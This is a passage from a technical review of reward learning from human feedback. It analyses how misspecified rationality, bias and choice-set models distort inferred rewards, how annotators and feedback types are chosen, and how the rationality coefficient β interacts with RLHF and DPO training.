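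In all the failures, the candidate reward functions also explained the behaviour about equally well, so the learner had no basis for choosing among them. For the extremely short-sighted people, a likely reason is that their routes look almost random to a learner that judges whole routes. The fitted β is then low, and at a low β every reward function predicts nearly random behaviour. The learner that knew the bias could still use these people's preferences about the next tile.

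This diagnosis explains why a learner may remain undecided, but a learner can also become confident in the wrong reward function. Suppose the learner considers two reward functions for the fork: the true one, which gives 1 point for the near branch and 3 for the far branch, and its reverse. If the short-sighted person takes the near branch 56 times out of 100, a learner with β = 1 is practically certain of the reverse. With β = 0.1 it is 92% certain, and with β = 0.01, 56%. Lowering β means the learner needs more choices to reach the same confidence, but it still favors the wrong reward function.

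### A wrong model can cost more than the bias

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) had earlier found a much larger penalty for ignoring bias. They simulated eight types of irrationality, including loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small random environments with 64 candidate reward functions. They compared a learner given the person's bias with one that assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality. In some cases the learner that made it would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior.

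Some irrational people were more informative than rational ones when the learner modelled them correctly. In a driving task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner gained only about 0.006 bits of information about the reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much speed mattered, and the learner gained 1 bit.

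The results of Chan and colleagues and of Ghosal and colleagues are compatible. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, which is a strong assumption, so some of the damage probably came from overconfidence that a fitted β would have reduced. They also scored each learner by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, which severely penalizes confident errors. Their experiments show that a high default β is dangerous with biased people, but not that every Boltzmann model is dangerous with them.

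They also found that a rough model of the bias is often enough. A learner that was given the type of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that modelled short-sightedness as heavy discounting when the person planned only a fixed number of steps ahead.

### How close the model has to be

In 2022, Hong and colleagues asked whether a rough model is enough in general. They showed by construction that, for any dataset with continuous actions and however small a model error we allow, there is a person who differs from the model by less than that and for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived. In their example, a person whose reward parameter is near 0 vastly overvalues a tiny range of actions that happens to include the one the learner observes, so the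 learner infers a parameter near 1.

Their reassuring result, the bound that keeps the expected squared error in proportion to the KL divergence, requires two conditions:

1. Under the correct model of the person, the true reward function is the only one that fits the data best.
2. Both the person's behaviour and the learner's model are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Plotted against these parameters, the log-probability of each action curves downwards everywhere, by at least a fixed amount c.

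Both conditions are hard to meet. The true reward function is rarely the best fit to a handful of answers, even if the model is right, so the result describes a learner with plenty of data. Taken literally, log-concavity also fails for any single comparison if the reward has several parameters, because the answer depends on only one combination of them. But the proof needs the curvature only for the dataset as a whole, and varied questions can provide that.

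Some natural behaviour violates the second condition too. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is best if a reward parameter is low or high, but not if it is in between, so the probability of going up falls and then rises as the parameter increases.

For misjudged dynamics, they bound the model error by

KL divergence ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward, γ the discount factor and Δ the largest total error in the believed transition probabilities. In their own gridworlds, with five actions, rewards up to 3 and γ = 0.98, an error of 0.01 allows a divergence of 750. The reward parameter there lies between 1 and 4, so the squared error can't exceed 9 anyway. The formula shows how the error scales but is far too loose to serve as a guarantee.

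The experiments are more reassuring, since small model errors led to small reward errors in gridworlds and a lunar landing game. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The learner's estimate of the pad's location improved as its model of the player moved from near-optimal play towards this policy. But the experiment was designed to move the model straight towards the truth, and an attempt to improve a model of a real person may move it in another direction.

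Skalse and Abate reject this framing because several reward functions usually fit equally well. They also consider squared error a poor measure, because two reward functions with tiny values can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite order. Using a distance based on those rankings, they prove that for any continuous model of behaviour, including Boltzmann's, no useful guarantee is possible if the observed policy deviates even slightly from the model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had suggested that almost correct dynamics would presumably produce a similar ranking of policies, but the 2024 results show that this is not guaranteed.

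Their theorems concern the worst case over very broad sets of reward functions. They suggest that restricting the candidates could remove the most troublesome pairs, as long as the true reward function remains a candidate. A learner with four tile colours may therefore be safer than the theorems imply, but nobody has proved this for the coloured grid.

### Options the person never had

The learner can also be wrong about the choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger pack concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

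If the person does something outside the assumed set, the learner knows at once that the set is wrong and can fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues studied the cases without this warning. In four gridworlds with lava, simulated people gave the best demonstration available to them. The researchers measured the reward lost in comparison with a learner that knew the right choice set, so the loss can be negative:

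| Best option is in | The learner's set, compared with the person's | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sets | Leaves out some options | 0.04 |
| Both sets | Adds some options | −0.04 |
| Both sets | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 |
| The learner's set only | Adds some options | 0.23 |
| The learner's set only | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.06 |

A learner that is wrong about which options the person had makes only a mild mistake as long as the person could have chosen the best option. The mistake is worst when the learner includes better options that the person didn't have and leaves out the worse ones that the person rejected. The person's choice may then be the worst in the learner's set, in which case the learner infers the opposite of what the person wants.

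A small example reproduces this. A person who dislikes lava can reach the goal only by crossing 10 or 12 lava tiles, and chooses 10. The learner considers three equally likely reward functions, in which each lava tile is worth −1, 0 or +1, and assumes β = 1:

| Lava tiles on the paths the learner considers | Dislikes lava | Indifferent | Likes lava |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 12 (correct) | 59% | 33% | 8% |
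| 10, 12, 14 | 71% | 27% | 1% |
| 0, 2, 10, 12 | 0.01% | 68% | 32% |
| 0, 2, 10 | 0.003% | 25% | 75% |

Adding a worse path does no harm here, but adding better ones makes the learner infer that the person doesn't mind lava. If the learner also omits the 12-tile path, it infers that the person likes lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options when in doubt, which makes the last kind of mistake less likely. This is sensible, but a large set also makes it easier to credit people with options they never had, as with the peanuts. The evidence is also thin. Each average comes from 24 cases, the median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, and a few extreme losses of up to 24.7 dominate the last row of their results.

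Demonstrations are more prone to this problem than comparisons because their choice set is implicit. For a comparison, the set is wrong only if the person ignores one of the two options. In one further test of demonstrations, simulated people considered only paths that end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an end. The learner assumed they had also rejected paths that avoid the lava and never reach the goal, and this error alone reduced the reward by 0.67. The interface can also shrink the choice set. In Ghosal and colleagues' user study, time pressure may have left some participants unable to steer along the best path even if they knew it.

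### Avoiding a bias by switching feedback type

If a bias affects only one type of feedback, the learner can request another type. Ghosal and colleagues give the example of people who misjudge how the world responds to their actions. These false beliefs make their demonstrations worse, because demonstrating requires planning, but don't affect their comparisons of finished trajectories, where the outcomes are already visible.

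The optimist from the earlier example would demonstrate the risky route 98% of the time. When comparing finished trajectories, the same person prefers a win of 5 on the risky route to the safe route 98% of the time, and prefers the safe route to a risky attempt that won nothing 73% of the time. An unbiased person with β = 1 would answer the same way. The learner must show what happened, though, because an optimist who compares descriptions of two plans has to predict the outcomes, and the bias returns.

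This argument is convincing, but Ghosal and colleagues didn't test it. The only bias they simulated for comparisons and stops was short-sightedness, which affects both. Fitting β hardly helped with stops, but it helped substantially with comparisons over a narrower range of discount factors. Outside that range, even the learner that knew the bias couldn't recover the reward from comparisons. The mislabelled language-model data also showed that comparisons are not immune to bias in general.

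Expected information gain does not account for any of this, because the learner computes it on the assumption that the Boltzmann model is right. It treats a biased feedback type as merely noisy, if the fitted β is low, or even as reliable. The designer therefore has to weigh the bias separately, and the right choice depends on how many answers the learner will get. Suppose demonstrations overstate the value of a tile by 0.2 on average, with a random error of 0.5 each, while comparisons are unbiased but have a random error of 1. After n independent answers, the mean squared errors are

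0.04 + 0.25/n for demonstrations and 1/n for comparisons

Demonstrations are more accurate for up to 18 answers, but comparisons are more accurate for 19 or more, because additional answers reduce random error but not bias.

### Checking whether the model fits

Held-out prediction is the easiest check to run, but it needs a benchmark for how predictable the person is, which repeated questions can provide. If a person gives the same answer to a repeated comparison 90% of the time, and every comparison is about equally hard, then someone who knew the person's tendencies exactly could predict about 95% of the answers. A learner that predicts only 70% is missing something other than noise, either a bias or a feature of the reward. Here too, the repeats should be far apart, in case people remember their answers.

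The held-out questions should also come from a different layout. At the fork, a learner that assumes the person is far-sighted with β = 1 can fit a short-sighted person's choices perfectly by valuing the far branch at 0.75. If the designer then moves the 3-point reward one step closer, the person takes that branch 62% of the time, but the learner still predicts 44%.

A designer who can give people known reward functions, as in calibration, should also fit β separately for each reward function, with all rewards on the same scale. For the short-sighted person at the fork, β is about −0.1 when the near reward is 1 and the far reward is 3, and about 1.4 when the rewards are swapped. With 20 choices for each reward function, this difference is nearly three times its standard error. Smaller differences may be due to chance. A β that changes with the reward function is a warning sign, but a stable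 β is only weak evidence that the fit is sound, since β was also stable in some of the cases where fitting failed.

The designer can run a more direct test on the same data by holding out one known reward function at a time, as in the user study by Ghosal and colleagues, and measuring the regret. Testing each feedback type separately shows which type leads to the right behaviour, whatever its β.

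When no known reward is available, the designer can learn one reward function from demonstrations alone and another from comparisons alone, then measure the loss when each is evaluated under the other. A loss larger than the uncertainty in the two estimates suggests that at least one feedback type is biased, but doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence that neither is biased, because a bias such as short-sightedness can distort both in the same direction.

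If these checks fail, the designer can add a parameter for a suspected bias, such as the person's discount factor, and fit it together with β on the known reward functions. The results of Chan and colleagues suggest that even a rough model of the bias can help. The designer should keep the extra parameter only if it improves predictions in new layouts.

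## Many annotators and large reward models

In the methods described so far, one person answers all the learner's questions. Language-model developers instead collect comparisons from large groups of annotators, who often disagree. Freedman and colleagues point to three such projects where annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. All three projects still modelled the answers as if they came from one person.

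No single β describes a group of annotators who differ in reliability. Suppose half the annotators have β = 0.1 and the other half have β = 10. Together they pick the better option 62% of the time when the reward gap is 0.1, 76% when it is 1, and 87% when it is 10. To match these rates, a single annotator would need a β of 4.8 at the smallest gap, 1.2 at the middle one, and 0.19 at the largest.

If the learner knows who gave each answer, it can use a separate β for each annotator and choose whom to ask.

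### When a less rational annotator is more informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a less rational annotator can be the better one to ask, even if the learner knows everyone's β. Boltzmann-rational people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so their mistakes help the learner estimate how much better one option is. A highly rational annotator rarely errs, and so reveals only which option is better.

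Two earlier examples, each with two equally likely candidate reward functions, show the difference. In the first, either A is better by 1 or B is. In the second, A is better by either 1 or 10. The expected information gain from one answer is:

| Annotator's β | Which option is better? | How much better is A? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.002 bits | 0.033 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.044 bits | 0.199 bits |
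| 1 | 0.160 bits | 0.149 bits |
| 3 | 0.725 bits | 0.024 bits |
| 10 | 0.999 bits | 0.00002 bits |

An annotator with β = 10 is the best person to ask in the first case but useless in the second, because they would choose A under either candidate.

Barnett and colleagues find the same pattern when the learner's belief is a normal distribution. If the belief is centred on zero, or very wide, a higher β is better. If it is narrow and lies to one side of zero, a lower β can be better. For a very narrow belief, the information that one answer gives about the size of the gap is

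β² · p · (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the annotator picks the better option. As with the calibration questions earlier, this is highest when β times the gap is about 2.4. If the learner believes that A is better by about 2.4, an answer from someone with β = 1 is therefore worth about 70 times as much as one from someone with β = 4.

In Barnett and colleagues' simulation, a learner estimated the weights of cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness in restaurant preferences. It could ask 21 annotators, with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4, about 100 random pairs of restaurants. Choosing the annotator whose answer was expected to leave the smallest error gave more accurate weights than always asking the most rational annotator, always asking one with β = 1, or picking at random. The learner began with highly rational annotators and moved to less rational ones as it became more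 certain of the weights.

The reward scale in this simulation favours the less rational annotators. The weights range from −10 to 10, so the reward gap between two random restaurants is typically about 30 points. At that gap, even an annotator with β = 1 almost never makes a mistake, and the ideal β for measuring the gap would be 0.08.

The simulation also scores the learner on the overall scale of the weights, even though that scale doesn't affect any recommendation. Highly rational annotators can reveal the ratios between weights through varied comparisons, but almost nothing about the scale. Part of the measured advantage may therefore be useless in practice.

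The result also depends on the Boltzmann model. If an annotator instead misclicks 20% of the time regardless of how large the gap is, their mistakes contain no information about its size. An annotator who misclicks less often is then always at least as informative.

### When to ask at all

Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner asks a question at every step. In the hidden utility bandit of Freedman and colleagues, the learner decides at each step whether to act or ask. If it acts, it chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives an item whose value it can't see. If it asks, an annotator compares two items, and the learner pays that annotator's fee and earns nothing in that step. The learner tries to maximize its total reward, with later rewards discounted.

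In their example, a system recommends conferences to a PhD student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% application and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The student ranks the paper types in the same order in both cases, so to choose the right conference the system needs to know how much more the student values one type than another.

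Freedman and colleagues' method, active teacher selection, treats this as a planning problem with a hidden state, which consists of the items' values and how often each arm produces each item. Before each step, the learner simulates many possible futures, including the answers it might get, and takes the action with the best simulated results. It can therefore ask a question that a greedy learner would skip because the answer improves its results only several steps later.

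The experiments covered 20 recommendation problems, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. The system could ask any of three professors, whose β values were 0, 0.01 and 50. It earned more discounted reward than learners that explored for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped asking. When it could choose when to ask but the professor was picked at random, it typically failed to find the best conference.

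The comparison with the simpler learners is less convincing because those learners relied on the professor with β = 0.01, who prefers application papers to theory papers only 52% of the time despite a gap of 7.

Freedman and colleagues say this noisy professor can be more informative than the rational one, because mistakes reveal the size of a gap. That is true in principle, but measuring a gap with a standard error of 1 would take about 40,000 answers from this professor. The accuracy of the system's estimates probably comes more from its limited set of possible values than from the professor's mistakes.

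In the vaccine-testing case, three COVID-19 tests serve as annotators. The arms are vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine, with expected values of 7.5, 5.75 and 5.0. A symptom survey costs $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a PCR test $62, or 0.006, 0.21 and 0.31 on the value scale. Active selection identified the best vaccine with few tests. The learners with a fixed exploration period also found it but tested too much.

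However, a learner that picked arms at random and never tested earned slightly more than active selection. Freedman and colleagues attribute this to the cost of tests, but a test reduces earnings mainly by using up a step. A PCR test costs 0.31, while vaccine A would have earned 7.5 in that step. The difference in price between the survey and the PCR test is only 4% of that 7.5. The case is therefore useful for studying when to test, but much less useful for studying how price should affect the choice of test.

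### Choosing the comparison and the annotator together

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the annotator and the comparison at the same time. They give each annotator a separate β for each topic, since someone may judge answers about law well and answers about music badly. The reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from a prompt and a response, and the learner estimates the weights.

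They use a criterion from the statistics of experiments, D-optimality. The learner's uncertainty about the weights forms an ellipsoid around its best estimate, and each question should shrink the volume of this ellipsoid as much as possible. If z is the difference between the features of the two responses and H is the matrix of information collected so far, the best question is the one with the highest score

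S = β² · p · (1 − p) · zᵀH⁻¹z

The factor zᵀH⁻¹z measures how uncertain the learner still is about this difference. The rest is the same expression as in the restaurant example, so the ideal annotator for a given comparison again has a β of about 2.4 divided by the gap. The learner should give close comparisons to its most rational annotators, but may learn more about obvious comparisons from a less rational one. If the posterior is roughly normal, the expected information gain is about ½ · log₂(1 + S), so D-optimality and information gain favour the same question.

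The true gaps are unknown, so the learner computes p from its current estimate of the weights, which it updates after each answer.

In a simulation with 20 annotators, five topics and 10,000 possible comparisons, Liu and colleagues measured the average distance between the learned and true weights after 1,000 answers:

| | Annotator chosen actively | Annotator chosen at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
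| Comparison chosen actively | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| Comparison chosen at random | 2.16 | 3.30 |

Choosing both the comparison and the annotator works best, and choosing the comparison matters more. But the true weights have a length of only 1.12, so setting them all to zero would give a smaller error than any of the four methods. The table therefore shows which method is better, but it doesn't show that 1,000 answers are enough to learn the weights.

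The annotators' β values lie between 0 and 2, and the average gap across the possible comparisons is about 0.27. The ideal β for a gap of that size is about 9, so the most rational annotator is usually the best choice. This simulation therefore doesn't depend much on the insight that noisier people can be more informative.

Liu and colleagues also tested a learner that used the wrong β values to select questions. They added a random amount of up to 1, 2 or 3 to each value, and the resulting behaviour hardly got worse. This fits the earlier finding that a wrong β does less harm in choosing a question than in interpreting the answer. However, the test covered only overestimates.

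### Real annotators

The same researchers then used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of responses from many language models. They turned the ratings into 42,306 comparisons, sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and gave each of the 308 combinations of group and topic its own β. They estimated the β values together with the reward weights, then kept them fixed while the learner selected 5,000 answers.

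They set β to 1 for every group on the first topic to fix the scale. One fixed value would have been enough, because all groups share the same reward function. Fixing all 14 also assumes that every group is equally reliable on that topic.

The budget of 5,000 doesn't include the answers used to estimate β. If it did, each combination would have only about 16 answers, and even 20 left β very uncertain in the earlier calibration example.

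To test the learned reward functions, Liu and colleagues had each of them pick the best of two to four responses to a question. The average human score of the chosen responses was:

| Chosen actively | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison and annotator | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotator only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparison only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both gained 1.0 and 0.5 points over random selection, which are small but statistically significant differences. Choosing only the comparison did worse than random selection, although it had helped a lot in the simulation. One possible reason is that 5,000 answers provide fewer than two for each of the model's 3,072 weights.

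The gains were larger on some other benchmarks. With batches of 50, the reward function from joint selection picked the better response in 91% of cases on an easy set of general instructions, compared with 79% for random selection. On coding tasks in six programming languages, joint selection scored 56% to 63% and random selection 53% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Unreliable, or just different?

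Barnett et al., Freedman et al. and Liu et al. all assume that annotators share one reward function and differ only in how well they follow it. If people want different things, giving each person a separate β can make the result worse.

Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer the shorter of two correct answers and 30% always prefer the longer one. A learner that assumes a shared reward function will infer that short answers are better and that the other 30% are always wrong. If β can't be negative, the learner sets theirs to zero and, as explained earlier, never queries them again.

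Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, which could lead a system to consult some groups too rarely. They suggest checking the estimates for such bias and limiting how unevenly the system distributes its questions.

In their 2026 survey of learning from human feedback, Liu and colleagues argue that researchers must first decide whether to estimate an average reward function, one for each group, one for each person, or a compromise acceptable to all. Having a β for each annotator doesn't settle this question. In the test with repeated questions, an annotator who disagrees with the majority but gives the same answer each time probably has different preferences or a consistent bias, whereas a noisy annotator would often change their answer.

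### Reward models without a fixed scale

The meaning of β also changes when the reward model is a large neural network. As the survey explains, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula without a β. Nothing limits the size of the rewards, so with enough data the network learns the true reward multiplied by the annotators' β.

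This doesn't change which response ranks highest, but it does affect the next step. Developers train the language model to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, and a number τ sets how strongly they penalise departures from it. The probability of a response under the best policy is proportional to

(probability under the reference model) · exp(β · reward / τ)

where β is the annotators' true rationality coefficient. Halving β therefore has the same effect as doubling τ. Suppose the reference model gives two responses with equal probability, one is better by 1, and τ is 0.5. With annotators at β = 1, the trained model gives the better response 88% of the time. With annotators at β = 0.5, it does so only 73% of the time.

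With plenty of data, overestimating the annotators' reliability therefore makes the trained model more cautious. With few answers or a fixed reward scale, the dangers described earlier remain. If reliability varies by topic, training also changes the model most on the topics where annotators are most consistent.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, leads to the same formula. Papers on this method use β for the penalty strength τ, and this β is easy to confuse with the rationality coefficient.

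A network that learns from only one feedback type can absorb that type's β into its reward scale. If it learns from several types, it can't absorb every β this way, because each type may have a different one. Leaving β out then amounts to assuming that people are equally rational when giving each type of feedback.

### Six feedback types in simulation

Metz and colleagues compared six feedback types in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and highway driving. They generated the feedback from the true reward function or from expert policies, and trained a neural reward model on each type:

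| Feedback type | What the simulated person provides | What the reward model learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | a score from 1 to 10 for a short clip | to predict the score |
| Comparison | the better of two clips | to rank it higher |
| Demonstration | a clip of expert behaviour | to rank it above random behaviour |
| Correction | a better version of a clip | to rank it above the original |
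| Description | the average reward of a group of similar states and actions | to predict this number |
| Descriptive preference | the better of two such groups | to rank it higher |

Each dataset contained 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups. The researchers trained an agent on each learned reward model and repeated this with five datasets.

In three environments, some feedback types led to agents as good as the expert. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Comparisons, the usual choice, were often no better than the alternatives.

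The descriptions have an unfair advantage, however, because they give the reward model average true rewards for 10,000 small groups of states and actions, while a rating compresses up to 50 steps into a single score. No person could provide such descriptions reliably, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them would be difficult.

The researchers also added noise. Reward models trained on descriptions remained the most stable, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. Those trained on demonstrations started with a lower correlation but were less sensitive to noise. With corrections, moderate noise sometimes improved the agent, perhaps because it kept the reward model from relying on tiny differences between clips.

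These results depend on how the researchers matched noise levels across feedback types. The noise added to ratings is proportional to ten points, roughly the full range of the scale. The noise added to demonstrations is proportional to the standard deviation of the states and actions, which is never more than half their range. At the same nominal level, ratings therefore receive at least twice as much noise relative to their spread, before the researchers cut off values outside the scale. This makes it harder to conclude that demonstrations are inherently more robust.

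Learned rewards that matched the true reward more closely did not reliably produce better agents. With a humanoid robot, agents performed nearly as well as the expert even though the learned rewards correlated poorly with the true ones. With a four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the agent did much worse than the expert. Designers who compare feedback types should therefore measure the trained agent's behaviour as well as the reward model's accuracy.

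### Combining types and choosing between them

Metz and colleagues combined the feedback types by averaging the predictions of all six reward models. In a second version, they gave more weight to more certain predictions. The combination matched the best single type for one running robot, but it was no better than the average single type for a two-legged walker. Preliminary tests suggested that combining only some of the types works better than combining all six.

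Basing these weights on certainty is risky because a reward model trained on consistently biased feedback can be very certain but wrong, and would still receive a high weight. In the single posterior that Baur and colleagues compute from all the answers, the weight of each feedback type depends instead on the assumed model of the person, which can also be wrong.

Combining types is different from choosing which to request. Metz and colleagues train on fixed datasets and leave active selection to future work. The following table compares their study with the methods for choosing annotators, and with two earlier methods that do choose between feedback types:

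| Method | What the learner chooses | Where β comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barnett and colleagues | annotator | known for each annotator |
| Freedman and colleagues | when to ask, and which annotator | known or estimated for each annotator |
| Liu and colleagues | comparison and annotator | known in simulation; estimated by group and topic for PRISM, then fixed |
| Metz and colleagues | nothing | infinite for all types in the main experiments |
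| INQUIRE | feedback type and query | fixed at 20 for all types |
| Ghosal and colleagues | feedback type and query | fitted for each type |

The three methods with a β for each annotator use only comparisons, so they don't need one for each feedback type. Ghosal and colleagues fit a β for each feedback type, but for one person at a time and a reward function with four parameters.

In the usual language-model pipeline that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, the designer fixes the order of feedback types in advance. People first write good responses, which train the language model directly, and then compare responses to train the reward model. The reasons they give are that written responses are expensive and that comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

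A learner that chose between requesting comparisons and requesting written responses would need a separate β for each. With PRISM's groups and topics, that would mean 616 values instead of 308. The learner would also have to estimate how likely a person is to write a particular response out of all possible texts. Demonstrations in the coloured grid raise the same problem, but the choice set here is far larger.
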